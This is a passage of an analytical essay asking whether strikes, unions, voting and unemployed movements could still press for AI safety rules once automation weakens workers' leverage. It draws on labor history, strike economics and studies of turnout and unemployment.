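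However, these laws are weaker evidence against the worry than they appear. Unions were influential in the 1960s and a major source of support for the Democratic majorities that passed these laws, so unions may have mattered even when they didn't lead the campaign. The people who demanded safer cars and drugs also bought them, mostly with their wages, so manufacturers needed their trust. People who became unemployable would have less money to spend, and AI companies that sold mainly to other businesses might not need them as customers.

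### Why employers wanted workers' compensation

Employers themselves sometimes want a law, such as workers' compensation, which requires them to pay injured workers a set amount regardless of who was at fault. Before it existed, an injured worker had to prove in court that the employer had been negligent. He could still lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if he had been careless himself, or if the court decided he had accepted the risk when he took the job.

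Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that before workers' compensation laws, the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who got nothing. Under the new laws, which 43 states adopted between 1911 and 1921, payments were worth two to eight years' earnings in most states.

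Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, argue that employers supported such a large increase because the old system was becoming more expensive and much less predictable. Many employers preferred a known cost to the risk of a huge verdict. Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states with laws limiting non-railroad employers' defenses in court rose from 7 to 23, and the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts roughly tripled.

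Some employers had tried getting workers to give up the right to sue in exchange for guaranteed benefits, but courts generally refused to enforce such contracts if the worker had signed before the accident. Employers therefore needed a law to make the exchange binding.

Employers also didn't bear the full cost of workers' compensation. For non-union coal miners, lower wages offset the whole increase in expected benefits, and for non-union lumber workers they offset much of it. Fishback and Kantor think these workers were still better off, since they had found it hard to buy decent accident insurance on their own. Insurance companies gained business, as their workers' compensation premiums rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while they lost only about $41.5 million in the liability insurance it replaced.

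Workers' pressure still mattered, partly because it made the old system worse for employers. Unions had campaigned since the 1880s for laws that weakened employers' defenses in court. States with stronger unions then adopted workers' compensation sooner, as did states with a stronger manufacturing lobby. Once both sides wanted a law, they fought over how generous it would be. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* finds that organized labor helped raise benefits while employers in dangerous industries held them down. Union members also gained more from the benefits, because their wages fell much less than other workers' did.

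Workers' compensation laws were better at compensating people for accidents than at preventing them. Fatal accidents became less common in manufacturing but more common in coal mining. Fishback and Kantor suspect this is because accidents cost more to prevent in some industries, where an employer might find it cheaper to pay the victims' families.

This history fits Wright's model quite well because firms wanted some regulation for their own reasons, and workers' strength affected how much they got. AI companies that faced a growing number of unpredictable lawsuits might also come to want a federal standard, even if workers had no leverage left. But they would presumably want a cheap one that protected them from being sued, and it's unclear who would push for a more expensive one, as unions did. Fixed compensation would also do little to deter a catastrophe so large that the company responsible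 could never pay for it.

### Job blackmail

Unions have sometimes fought safety rules. In *Fear at Work* (1982), Richard Kazis and Richard Grossman described a tactic they called job blackmail, in which a company tries to get workers to help oppose a safety or environmental rule by telling them it will eliminate their jobs.

Kazis and Grossman argued that the threat was mostly empty. *Beyond the Myths of Environmental Regulation* (Bello, 1983), an enthusiastic review of their book, repeats their main figures. One study by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attributed 36,611 lost jobs to environmental rules over ten years, and another study estimated that pollution controls had created 524,000 jobs between 1970 and 1978. Kazis and Grossman worked for a group called Environmentalists for Full Employment, so they weren't neutral. Even if the totals are right, new jobs elsewhere are little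 comfort to someone whose own plant may close.

The UAW shows how a union's position can change when jobs are at risk. In 1970 it supported strict limits on car exhaust. By 1977, after a deep recession had put many of its members out of work, it had joined the carmakers in lobbying Congress to delay the limits, and Congress did. Later it opposed tougher fuel economy standards. It eventually supported regulation again, giving what the labor historian Jeremy Brecher calls "a stirring defense of EPA regulation" when the agency came under attack.

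Asbestos miners in Quebec went on strike in 1949 and 1975, partly over the dust that was damaging their lungs. But in later decades, as demand for asbestos collapsed in rich countries, their jobs came to depend on exports. Their unions joined the industry and the government in promoting asbestos abroad, arguing that people could use it safely. Much of it went to countries such as India, where many of the workers who handled it had little protection.

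Unions can also use safety as a bargaining chip. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Organized Labor's Green Blackmail*, construction unions raised environmental objections to several power plants that a company called Indeck wanted to build in upstate New York. When Indeck agreed to use union labor, the unions dropped their objections and urged the government to grant the permits. Heritage is a conservative think tank that generally opposes unions, so this account may well leave out the unions' side.

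If jobs became scarcer, job blackmail would probably work better, at least on people who still had jobs to lose. This could weaken demands for safety long before most people were unemployable. But job blackmail works by threatening the jobs that a dangerous industry provides, and frontier AI developers employ very few people compared with the number whose jobs they may eliminate. Most unions would have little to lose by supporting strict rules on these developers, although construction unions whose members build data centers are an exception.

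### Harm to people outside the workplace

Factories that use toxic chemicals can either release their waste into the air, water and ground or treat it, for example by recycling it or burning it for energy. Releasing it harms the neighbors and, to some extent, the workers. Treating it protects the neighbors but can endanger the workers who do it. Toxic waste is therefore an unusually direct test of whether unions protect outsiders when doing so puts their own members at risk.

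Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, used 605 union elections at American factories between 1990 and 2017 to compare factories where the union barely won with ones where it barely lost. Over the next three years, factories where the union barely lost cut on-site toxic releases by about 12% a year on average, while those where it barely won increased them by about 3%. On-site waste treatment fell sharply at the newly unionized factories compared with the others. Schauf and Schoonjans conclude that unions put their members' safety ahead of the environment.

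The effects on treatment were clearest in states without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers avoid paying for the unions that represent them. This supports the idea that union power was the cause. In a policy brief on the same research, Schoonjans (2025) reports that air quality within five miles of the factories also got substantially worse.

I would not lean too heavily on the exact numbers.

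The estimated drop in on-site treatment, 59 percentage points a year, is so large that it's hard to take at face value. When Schauf and Schoonjans also counted off-site releases, the increase in total releases wasn't statistically significant. They didn't observe what the unions asked for, so managers may have cut waste treatment on their own to save money after a union won, although financial strain didn't seem to explain the results. *Walking and Chewing Gum at the Same Time*, which uses different union records, similarly reports in its preliminary findings that unionized plants released more pollution overall but less of the substances most harmful to employees.

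Newly unionized factories had fewer catastrophic releases, meaning major leaks, fires and explosions that put workers in serious danger. They also did more to redesign products and processes to create less waste. Both changes benefited the neighbors as well as the workers.

Unions have been most reliable at preventing harm to their own members, and have protected other people mainly when the same measures protected both. That was often enough in coal mines. It's much less promising for frontier AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the union. A union that went on strike for better testing of AI models would bear all the losses from the strike and get only a tiny share of the benefit.

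Workers' leverage therefore explains past safety rules fairly well for workplace hazards, but much less well for the kind of rules frontier AI would need. The drug and car safety laws are closer precedents for AI rules, and they depended far more on voters than on strikers. If AI took away people's power to strike but politicians still needed their votes, the public might lose less of its ability to demand AI safety than the history of coal mining suggests.

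## What happens to a strike when employers can do without the strikers?

An employer has reason to give in to a strike when holding out would cost more than granting the demand. A rough formula for what the strike costs the employer is:

cost = daily revenue × share of output that stops × number of days

Suppose a company takes in $10 million a day, and its workers want safety measures that would cost it $100 million. If they can stop 80% of its output for 30 days, the strike costs the company $240 million, so granting the measures is cheaper. Now suppose AI takes over most of the work, and the same strike stops only 5% of output. The company loses $15 million, which is less than the measures would cost, so it refuses. The workers would have to strike for 200 days to cost it $100 million.

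The formula leaves a lot out. Lost revenue can overstate the damage from a strike, because the company saves on wages and materials and may be able to sell from stock or catch up on orders later. It can also understate the damage if customers leave for good. And strikers sometimes want something from a government rather than their employer, as the West Virginia miners did in 1969. But in all these cases, a strike that barely affects output is a weak threat. Shell came close to the 5% case in 1973, when supervisors and engineers kept its refineries running.

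### How long workers can hold out

Strikers lose money too. Suppose a worker normally earns $200 a day and gets $50 a day in strike pay from the union. A 30-day strike costs that worker $4,500, which many could cover from savings, but a 200-day strike costs $30,000, which few could. If the worker can find part-time work at $100 a day, the cost of the longer strike falls to $10,000.

Automation could therefore reduce the damage a strike does to an employer each day. If it also eliminates the other jobs strikers might take, it could reduce how long they can hold out.

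Strikes tend to be more common when jobs are plentiful. In *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity*, Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) studied American strikes from 1952 to mid-1967. When unemployment was one percentage point lower, there were about 123 more strikes a quarter, against an average of about 980. They suggest that when unemployment is low, strikers can find part-time work more easily and union leaders worry less that a big raise will lead to job losses.

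Later research is less consistent. *Is Strike Behavior Cyclical?* (Harrison and Stewart, 1994) also found more strikes in good times in Canada, but the evidence was weaker for strikes that began when a contract expired. *Cyclical Fluctuations in Strike Activity* (McConnell, 1990) found that American strikes in 1970–81 were most common in regions with low unemployment but in industries doing badly compared with the rest of the economy. This fits the formula quite well, because workers in those regions could find other jobs, while companies with few orders had less to lose from a strike and so less reason to settle.

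For safety rules, whether workers win matters more than how often they strike. *A Good Time to Stay Out?* (Devereux and Hart, 2008) used records of 10,870 strikes at British engineering companies between 1920 and 1970. Before the Second World War, about 40% of strikes over pay succeeded, and each extra percentage point of national unemployment cut the chance of success by about 3 points. After the war, about 75% of strikes succeeded, and each extra point of unemployment cut the chance by about 6 points.

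The post-war estimate was about the same for strikes over pay and strikes over other issues, but it was statistically significant only for the other issues. When Devereux and Hart used local unemployment figures from the 1960s instead, they found no significant effect on success. I think the evidence suggests that scarce jobs make strikes less likely to succeed. But national unemployment stayed at or below about 2% in the post-war years Devereux and Hart studied, so we can't use the 6-point figure to estimate how large the effect would be in an economy with little work for people.

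### The strikes of the 1930s

Some of the biggest strikes in American history happened when jobs were very scarce. About 22% of the labor force was unemployed in 1934 and 14% in 1937. These figures count people with government relief jobs as unemployed. Darby calculates in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that counting them as employed would lower the rate by 4 to 7 points in these years, but many people would still have been looking for work.

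In 1934 a strike by West Coast dockworkers shut down shipping from San Diego to Seattle for 83 days, according to the National WWII Museum's *1936, a Year for the Worker*. In 1937 there were 4,740 strikes involving about 1.86 million workers, according to Crowther's *Analysis of Strikes in 1937* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1938). That was the most strikes in any year up to then, though more than twice as many workers had taken part in 1919.

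Part of the explanation may be that unemployment had fallen from about 25% in 1933 and new federal laws promised workers the right to organize. Strikes became less frequent every month in the second half of 1937, as a new recession began. But an improving economy can't be the whole explanation, since employers could still hire from a large pool of unemployed people.

Strikers found ways to keep employers from replacing them. In January 1937, workers at General Motors occupied the main assembly plant in Flint, Michigan, instead of walking out, which made it much harder to replace them. Macmillan's *Empowering Labor* reports that the plant's production fell from 15,000 cars a week to 150. General Motors eventually agreed to bargain with the union. In Toledo, Ohio, in 1934, members of a local organization of the unemployed joined strikers at the Electric Auto-Lite plant, according to *Mass Strikes*,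 an encyclopedia entry. These unemployed people might otherwise have taken the strikers' jobs.

Neither tactic seems likely to work against automation. General Motors needed people to build cars, so it lost almost all of the plant's output when nobody would or could replace the strikers. A company whose software does the work has no replacement workers for strikers to block at a picket line or persuade to join them. Most of the unemployed in the 1930s were also still employable, and companies would hire them again once sales recovered.

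Crowther counted 65 strikes on government relief projects in 1937, involving about 52,000 workers. These may be the closest thing to strikes by people whom no private employer wanted. They show that relief workers could still organize and refuse to work. But a government that creates jobs mainly to give people an income presumably loses much less from a strike than General Motors did.

### A few indispensable workers

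Automation can also make a strike more powerful. Suppose AI does 90% of a company's tasks but can't do the other 10%, which are essential to producing anything. If the people who do those tasks strike, all output stops. A 30-day strike at the $10-million-a-day company would then cost it $300 million, more than the strike in which workers stopped 80% of output. A strike's power depends on how much production relies on the strikers, which can be far more than their share of the work.

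A small group is also cheaper to support. Over 30 days, a $15 million strike fund could pay 10,000 strikers $50 a day or 1,000 strikers $500 a day.

A small group is also cheaper to buy off. The company could offer each of the 1,000 workers $50,000 to drop the safety demand, which would cost $50 million, half as much as the safety measures. The same offer to 10,000 workers would cost $500 million. So a few indispensable workers, perhaps including some AI company staff and chip workers, might have a lot of leverage and still not win much safety for anyone else. That would depend on how much they cared about safety compared with money.

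Coal mining had moved some way in this direction by 1969. West Virginia had well over 100,000 coal miners around 1950. Companies then brought in machines that cut and loaded coal in one operation, and by 1969 about 43,000 miners produced roughly as much coal as the larger workforce had. John L. Lewis, president of the miners' union, had accepted the machines in return for high wages and a health and pension fund. The remaining miners could still shut down nearly the whole industry because the machines didn't run without them.

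### The 1960 dock agreement

Dockworkers on the West Coast made a similar trade, and we know a good deal about its terms and what followed. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), agreed to let employers use labor-saving machines, change working methods and stop hiring men they didn't need. The text, in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), sets out what the workers got in return:

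- Employers would pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years.
- The fund would guarantee registered dockworkers a certain number of hours' pay a week if the new methods left them with less work. It wouldn't cover hours lost because trade was slow.
- It would also pay for benefits such as early retirement.

Employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund if workers broke the agreement by stopping work. Workers could still stop over a genuine health or safety hazard, but the union had to promise not to use safety as "a gimmick."

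*Mechanization on the Waterfront*, an article on the San Francisco local history site FoundSF, says the union's leaders thought they could resist the machines for only so long. It estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. That is roughly seven times the $27.5 million that employers had promised to pay into the fund, although dockworkers also got raises and better pensions.

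Between 1960 and 1977, cargo through Pacific ports nearly tripled while the hours dockworkers spent handling it fell by half, according to figures in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979). The Los Angeles Times article *Port Labor Deal Struck* reports that the switch to containers eliminated thousands of union jobs but that dockworkers' wages rose dramatically.

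The remaining dockworkers could still close the ports. By 1970 an hour of their work moved about 2.4 times as much cargo as it had in 1960. In July 1971 they began a strike that stopped work at every West Coast port outside Alaska. It lasted 134 days, not counting a long break under a court order that President Nixon obtained. Keesling reports that they won a 34.3% increase in wages and benefits over 17 months, along with a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. A charge of a dollar a ton on some containers helped pay for the guarantee.

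The 1960 agreement is encouraging for workers who can bargain early. Employers paid for the union's consent because they couldn't yet load a ship without its members. If the union had waited until employers could do without them, it would have had nothing to offer in return. But the union used its leverage to protect the men who already had these jobs, and the guarantee didn't cover people who might have become dockworkers later, let alone the general public.

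Many workers who face replacement by AI aren't organized well enough to make such a deal. In *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, July 2026), Paolo Natali argues that AI is eliminating jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as a group with common interests. He notes that the first certified union at a major American tech company formed only in 2022. His evidence for the broader claim is mostly anecdotal, and workers can sometimes organize quickly when they feel threatened. Still, most software engineers and paralegals lack the kind of strong union that the dockworkers had long before containers arrived.

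### When human work stops being a bottleneck

The remaining miners and dockworkers were powerful because machines couldn't do the rest of their work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens if AI eventually can. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply will keep growing.

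He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if people or machines don't do more and more of it, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps customer support, doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing.

Restrepo shows that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these tasks, the amount done would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and the task would hold back growth more and more until it was worth using computing power to do it. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because the computing power needed to replace them is more valuable elsewhere.

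In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output that each unit of computing power produces. In today's economy, production mostly requires both people and machines, so output would collapse if everyone stopped working. The plus sign means that in Restrepo's long run, people's work adds to what machines produce. If everyone went on strike, the share of output lost would be H / (Q + H).

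When Q and H are equal, a strike by everyone stops half of output. When Q is 99 times as large as H, it stops 1%. As computing power keeps growing, the share gets closer and closer to zero. Restrepo concludes: "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do all economically valuable work.)

Employers could do without strikers even if everyone remained employable. In Restrepo's model, people still earn wages because their work frees computing power for other uses. Total wages are at least as high as before AI, provided that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. If people also have to compete with AI for things like land and energy, wages could fall. So a society might have decent jobs for nearly everyone and still lose almost nothing if they all went on strike. Low unemployment would then be a poor sign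 of whether workers still had leverage.

Some workers could keep leverage over their own employers. If a hotel's guests wanted human staff, a strike might still close the hotel and win better safety rules there. But the rest of the economy would carry on, so the strike would put little pressure on an AI company or a government.

In one of two extreme cases Restrepo considers, computing power is plentiful and companies automate each task as soon as someone works out how. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn far more than before, until AI learns the last of those tasks and their wages suddenly drop. Restrepo doesn't discuss strikes, but these workers' power to stop production would presumably rise and fall much as their wages do. Before employers could do without them, they might have great leverage for a short time, with little warning of when it would end.

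In the other case, companies know how to automate a task but don't yet have enough computing power to make it worthwhile. Automation is then more gradual, but workers might lose most of their leverage while they still have their jobs. A company that already has software capable of doing their work could switch it on during a strike and put up with the higher cost for a few weeks.

The model has no dates, and the long run could be far away. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. By those estimates, eight billion brains have about 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all computers. This gap doesn't show how long people will be needed, because AI may do a job with much less computing power than a brain uses. Laws could also keep people indispensable for longer, for example by requiring a human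 doctor to approve a treatment.

### Is technology really the problem?

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, argues that people blame technology for damage that policy did. Its report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024), attributes American workers' loss of leverage since 1979 to deliberate choices: the government failed to protect the right to form unions from increasingly hostile employers, let the minimum wage lose value and allowed long periods of high unemployment.

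Their best argument is that workers didn't do worst when productivity, or output per hour of work, was growing fastest, as would be expected if new technology were the main cause. Productivity grew quickly in the decades after the Second World War, when unemployment was lower on average, and slowly in the past two decades. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity growth sped up, yet unemployment fell and most workers got real raises.

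Bivens and Zipperer also explain why machines haven't caused mass unemployment. They cite research finding that when productivity in one sector rises by 1%, employment there falls by about 0.1%. But the gain also creates extra income, and spending that income elsewhere adds almost as many jobs as the sector lost. Governments can help by keeping total spending high enough.

This is a good reply to the claim that technology alone weakened American workers, but it is less convincing about particular groups of workers. A better labor law, for example, wouldn't have made Shell's automated refineries harder to run without the strikers. Bivens and Zipperer accept that technology can eliminate specific jobs, and that powerful employers often use it to claim more of what a company produces.

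Mass unemployability would differ from labor's past losses of bargaining power. Extra spending creates jobs when businesses have to hire people to meet the demand. If machines could do the new jobs more cheaply, businesses would mostly buy more machines. Making it easier to form a union also doesn't change how much output stops when its members strike. If they can stop only 5% of output, a bigger strike fund lets them stay out longer, but they may need 200 days to do the damage that once took less than two weeks.

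Bivens and Zipperer admit that AI could be the exception, though they saw no evidence of that in March 2024. They advise strengthening unions, improving social insurance and keeping unemployment low. Even if AI is the exception, these measures could help a lot in the years before it replaces most workers, when strikes could still stop production and unions could still bargain over what came next.

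## Do people without work still vote, organize and get heard?

Unemployable people could still vote, and their votes would count as much as an executive's. The leverage this gave them would depend on whether they voted and whether anyone organized them.

### The village that lost its factory

In the early 1930s, Austrian socialists argued about whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. According to Marcus's *Austria*, Otto Bauer, leader of the Social Democrats, suggested settling the question by studying Marienthal, a small place south of Vienna. Its textile factory had closed in stages between mid-1929 and early 1930. Of Marienthal's 478 families, 367 lived entirely on unemployment relief, according to Beaumont (1934).

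The researchers, whose results Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published in *Marienthal* (1933), didn't want people to feel watched. They gave out clothes, ran a sewing class and sent students to help run the local political groups. McMurry (1933), in *When Men Eat Dogs*, reports some of what they counted:

- Political organizations lost 30% to 60% of their members, though they had cut their dues to a minimum. Most of the members who stayed had jobs or were students.
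- Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60%, even though it cost unemployed readers almost nothing.
- Loans from the free library fell by about half, though people had far more time to read.

Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, adds that people quit even political groups that charged no dues, and that they denounced one another more often every year.

Apathy seemed to explain why the villagers withdrew from politics. But they were also very poor, living on about one schilling a day each, and their relief payments shrank the longer they were out of work. Lazarsfeld sorted them by attitude. The 14% he called "unbroken" had an average income of 34 schillings a month, compared with 30 for the 47% he called "resigned" and 23 for the 39% he called "broken". Poverty may explain as much of the withdrawal as joblessness does. Villagers who quit a party may also still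 have voted, but neither Lazarsfeld nor McMurry reports how many villagers went to the polls.

### Who votes when unemployment is high?

American studies of turnout seem to contradict each other. Steven Rosenstone argued in *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) that people in economic trouble have little time or attention left for politics. Using a large government survey, he found that people who had recently lost their jobs were less likely to vote in 1974 than similar people with jobs. But Burden and Wichowsky found in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) that higher unemployment in a county brings more people to the polls. An earlier version of their research, covering the nine presidential elections from 1976 to 2008, found one extra point of turnout for every two points of unemployment in a state, according to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, *Unemployment and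 voter turnout*.

Both findings can be right, because Rosenstone's is about people who lose their jobs and Burden and Wichowsky's is about everyone. Burden and Wichowsky also found that unemployed people vote less than employed people. Suppose 60% of employed people and 53% of unemployed people vote, and unemployment rises from 5% to 10%. If only the people who lost their jobs changed their behavior, turnout in the workforce would fall by 0.35 points. For it to rise by 2.5 points instead, as the earlier estimate implies, turnout would have to rise by about 2.85 points among both employed and unemployed people. Most of the extra voters would be people who still had jobs and were presumably worried about the economy. There would be fewer such voters in an economy where most people had already lost their jobs.

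The seven-point gap in this example comes from *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (Aytaç, Rau and Stokes, 2018). The paper used the same survey as Rosenstone for all twenty national elections from 1974 to 2014, with about 112,000 interviews per election. Job loss significantly reduced turnout in 18 of the 20. The estimated drop was 7.6 points in 1982, when unemployment was highest, and 7.0 points in 2000, when it was lowest.

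In years of high unemployment, however, people who had lost their jobs tended to start voting again after a while. In 1982, someone who had been out of work for about three months was 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than someone who had just lost a job. In 2000, when unemployment was low, the difference was only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Aytaç and colleagues think the difference is political. People who lose their jobs when unemployment is low tend to blame themselves, and politicians have little reason to tell them otherwise. When unemployment is high, opposition candidates blame the party in power for the lost jobs, which makes unemployed people angry enough to vote. Bill Clinton used the word "jobs" thirteen times when he accepted the Democratic nomination in 1992. Bob Dole, running against Clinton four years later in a much better economy, used it twice in his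 acceptance speech.

They tested this idea on about 700 unemployed Americans shortly before the 2016 election. Some read a story about a woman struggling to find work, some read the same story followed by a passage blaming politicians, and the rest read neither. The story alone reduced feelings of guilt but didn't make people more likely to say they would vote. Adding blame made them angrier and raised their stated likelihood of voting by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among those who hadn't voted in 2012. The experiment measured only intentions to vote, but its results fit the survey results well. If the idea is right, people who lost their jobs to AI would be more likely to vote when a politician told them the government could have done something about it.

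Even the seven-point gap in turnout is small compared with how much automation could weaken strikes. If the gap stayed the same when everyone was unemployed, turnout in the example would be 53% instead of 60%. That's a crude extrapolation from an economy where most people have jobs, but unemployment would have to discourage voting far more than it has so far to make the vote useless.

### Following the same people in and out of work

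Unemployed people are more likely to be young and to have little education, and people with these traits vote less even when they have jobs. The seven-point estimate adjusts for such traits, but not for any the survey didn't ask about. A better method is to check whether the same person votes less often when unemployed.

In Norway's 2019 local elections, turnout was 25 percentage points lower among unemployed people than employed people. In a master's thesis, *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes*, Grøtting (2024) used official records to follow 977,404 people through three elections. She found that the same person was 2.1 points more likely to vote when unemployed. By this estimate, unemployment caused none of the gap.

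Studies in Sweden and Britain found the opposite. Österman and Brännlund (2023), in *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation*, used Swedish records from nine elections between 1970 and 2018, and Azzollini used British household surveys from 1991 to 2020. Grøtting puts their estimates at a drop in turnout of about 1.5 to 3 points. She thinks her monthly records are more reliable than the annual data in these studies, which can't always show whether someone lost a job before or after an election. Norway might also differ from Sweden and Britain. Either way, the effect of unemployment itself looks fairly small, at least in countries with generous benefits and plenty of jobs to return to.

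Both the Swedish and British studies found that the drop in turnout is larger for young people. In Germany, *Off to a Bad Start* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff, 2017) found that unemployment reduced political interest in early adulthood but not later. Österman and Brännlund also found a smaller drop in turnout among people who had worked where most of their colleagues voted, which suggests that people partly learn to vote at work. An experienced accountant who lost her job to AI would probably keep voting, but if her children never get a first job, they might never acquire the habit.

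*From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) studies places where many people lose their jobs at once. It uses about 85,000 notices that American employers filed before mass layoffs and plant closings, and compares counties that had a large layoff announcement with similar counties in the same state that didn't, in elections from 1996 to 2024. Turnout fell by 0.14 percentage points after an announcement, which could be due to chance. When the paper compares only elections for the same office, it finds a drop of 0.19 points, which probably wasn't due to chance.

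These effects are tiny partly because the layoffs were small. The typical layoff affected 206 workers, or 1.1% of the county's labor force. If each of those workers became seven percentage points less likely to vote, county turnout would fall by less than 0.1 points.

The study found less evidence that residents were heard. The layoff announcements slightly helped Democrats, mainly because some Republicans didn't vote, but they didn't detectably change who won, and there was no clear sign that voters punished the party in power. Residents of the affected counties received more unemployment insurance and food assistance, which rise automatically when people lose their jobs. They didn't receive more of the aid that politicians have more freedom to adjust, such as help with education and training. A layoff of 206 people is a poor guide to what would happen if millions lost their jobs, but the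 study shows that job loss can hurt a community without giving it much influence.

### What unions do for voters

Scattered voters have more influence when somebody organizes them. Unions do this by telling members what is at stake, reminding them to vote, and giving money and volunteers to candidates who might help them.

James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, measured what happens when unions lose strength. They studied right-to-work laws, which cut unions' income from the workers they represent. To separate the effects of the laws from other regional differences, they compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders from 1980 to 2016. After a state passed a right-to-work law:

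- Turnout fell by 2 to 3 points.
- The Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points.
- Unions gave less money to Democratic candidates, and potential Democratic voters were less likely to hear from anyone urging them to vote.
- Fewer people from working-class jobs served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

Only a few states passed these laws during the period, and a legislature that weakens unions may also make voting harder, so the estimates could include the effects of other policies. But comparing neighboring counties is a good method, and the changes in money and contact with voters are what we'd expect if weaker unions were the cause.

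Turnout in whole counties fell by about as much as it did among the Swedes and Britons who had lost their jobs, even though the county decline didn't require anyone to become unemployed. If AI eliminated the wages that pay for unions, the loss of organization might reduce workers' influence over elections more than any tendency of unemployed people not to vote.

### Organizing without jobs

Some people respond to losing a job by protesting. *Personal crises reduce voter turnout* (Dolan, 2025) describes research finding that Americans who lose a job, are evicted or have financial trouble are less likely to vote. The research also found that these crises can push some of them into other kinds of political action, especially when the crisis is already a political issue.

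The largest American test came in the 1930s. Communists set up Unemployed Councils in many cities, and socialists and other radicals built rival groups. Evergreen State College's *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing* describes Chicago leaders who put the most effort into organizing the poorest neighborhoods. At a 1932 demonstration, a speaker pointed out that the city's hotels had empty rooms while people slept in Grant Park.

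Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's *Poor People's Movements* (1977) describes the concessions that unemployed protesters won. Crowds carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes and occupied relief offices until officials paid. After Chicago police killed three people at an eviction protest in August 1931, the mayor temporarily suspended evictions. When officials halved relief payments the following year, thousands marched through downtown, and the city soon obtained federal money to reverse the cut.

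Piven and Cloward argue that this disorder made cities spend more on relief than they could afford and then demand help from Washington. In May 1933, Congress provided $500 million for relief, the first big federal program of its kind, and by the following winter about 20 million people depended on public aid. The protests probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. Franklin Roosevelt had just won a landslide, a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and many cities would have run out of money even without the protests.

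The movement then faded. Federal relief met the most urgent demands, and leaders who had organized sit-ins began negotiating complaints with relief officials. Most of the groups merged into a national organization, the Workers' Alliance, which lobbied Congress. In 1935 Roosevelt began replacing federal relief payments with public jobs, but there were never enough for most of the unemployed. The Alliance protested but won little. By the early 1940s, war production was giving its members ordinary jobs.

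Piven and Cloward blame the Alliance's leaders for trying to build a permanent organization. They argue that officials had made concessions because they feared disorder, and that the Alliance gave up this leverage without having enough votes or money to replace it. This seems too critical of organization, since Communist organizers had started many of the disruptive protests. But unlike a union of employed workers, the Alliance had members who could barely pay dues, and its ablest people had a strong reason to leave as soon as they found work.

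If AI made people unemployable, their movement wouldn't lose members to new jobs, so it might last longer. It would still need money, and it could use the tactics of the 1930s only if officials still had reason to fear a crowd.

### Why retirees are so powerful

Retired Americans are the best evidence that people can have a lot of political power without jobs. They can't strike, yet politicians are famously afraid of them.

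Andrea Campbell (2003), in *How Policies Make Citizens*, argues that Social Security, the federal pension program, helped turn older Americans from the worst-off age group into the most politically active one. It gave them enough money to take part in politics, and it gave them time by allowing more of them to retire. It also gave them a benefit to defend and gave politicians and interest groups a reason to court them. The effect was strongest among poorer retirees, who depend on Social Security most, even though poorer people generally take part in politics less.

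In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed a sharp cut in benefits for people who retired early. Eight days later, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing it. Poverty among Americans aged 65 and over fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2000, and rising Social Security benefits were a major reason.

Older people started organizing before they had these benefits. In the mid-1930s, about two million of them joined clubs supporting a plan by Francis Townsend, a California doctor, to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working. Congress never adopted the plan, but the campaign pressed politicians to act on old-age poverty while they were creating Social Security. So the benefit can't explain all of retirees' power. It seems likely that early organizing helped win the benefit, which then made much more organizing possible.

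### Would people replaced by AI be like retirees?

People without work would have more time for politics. Charles and Stephens (2013), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, found that turnout in elections for governor falls when local wages and employment rise, perhaps because busy people follow politics less. They found no such effect in presidential elections, which even busy people hear about. But free time didn't make people more political in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed around 1930, and in American surveys, unemployed people report spending much of their extra time on television, sleep and family.

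A secure income probably matters more. Before the 2014 elections, the Pew Research Center classified 63% of the most financially secure Americans as likely voters but only 20% of the least secure, according to Political Wire. Much of that gap must reflect education and age, but the gap fits what Lazarsfeld found about income and attitudes in Marienthal. Poverty also doesn't seem to make people trust the government that might help them. Brookings' *The financially insecure are less likely to vote and why that matters*, which analyzes the same research, reports that 49% of the least secure Americans called government almost always wasteful and inefficient.

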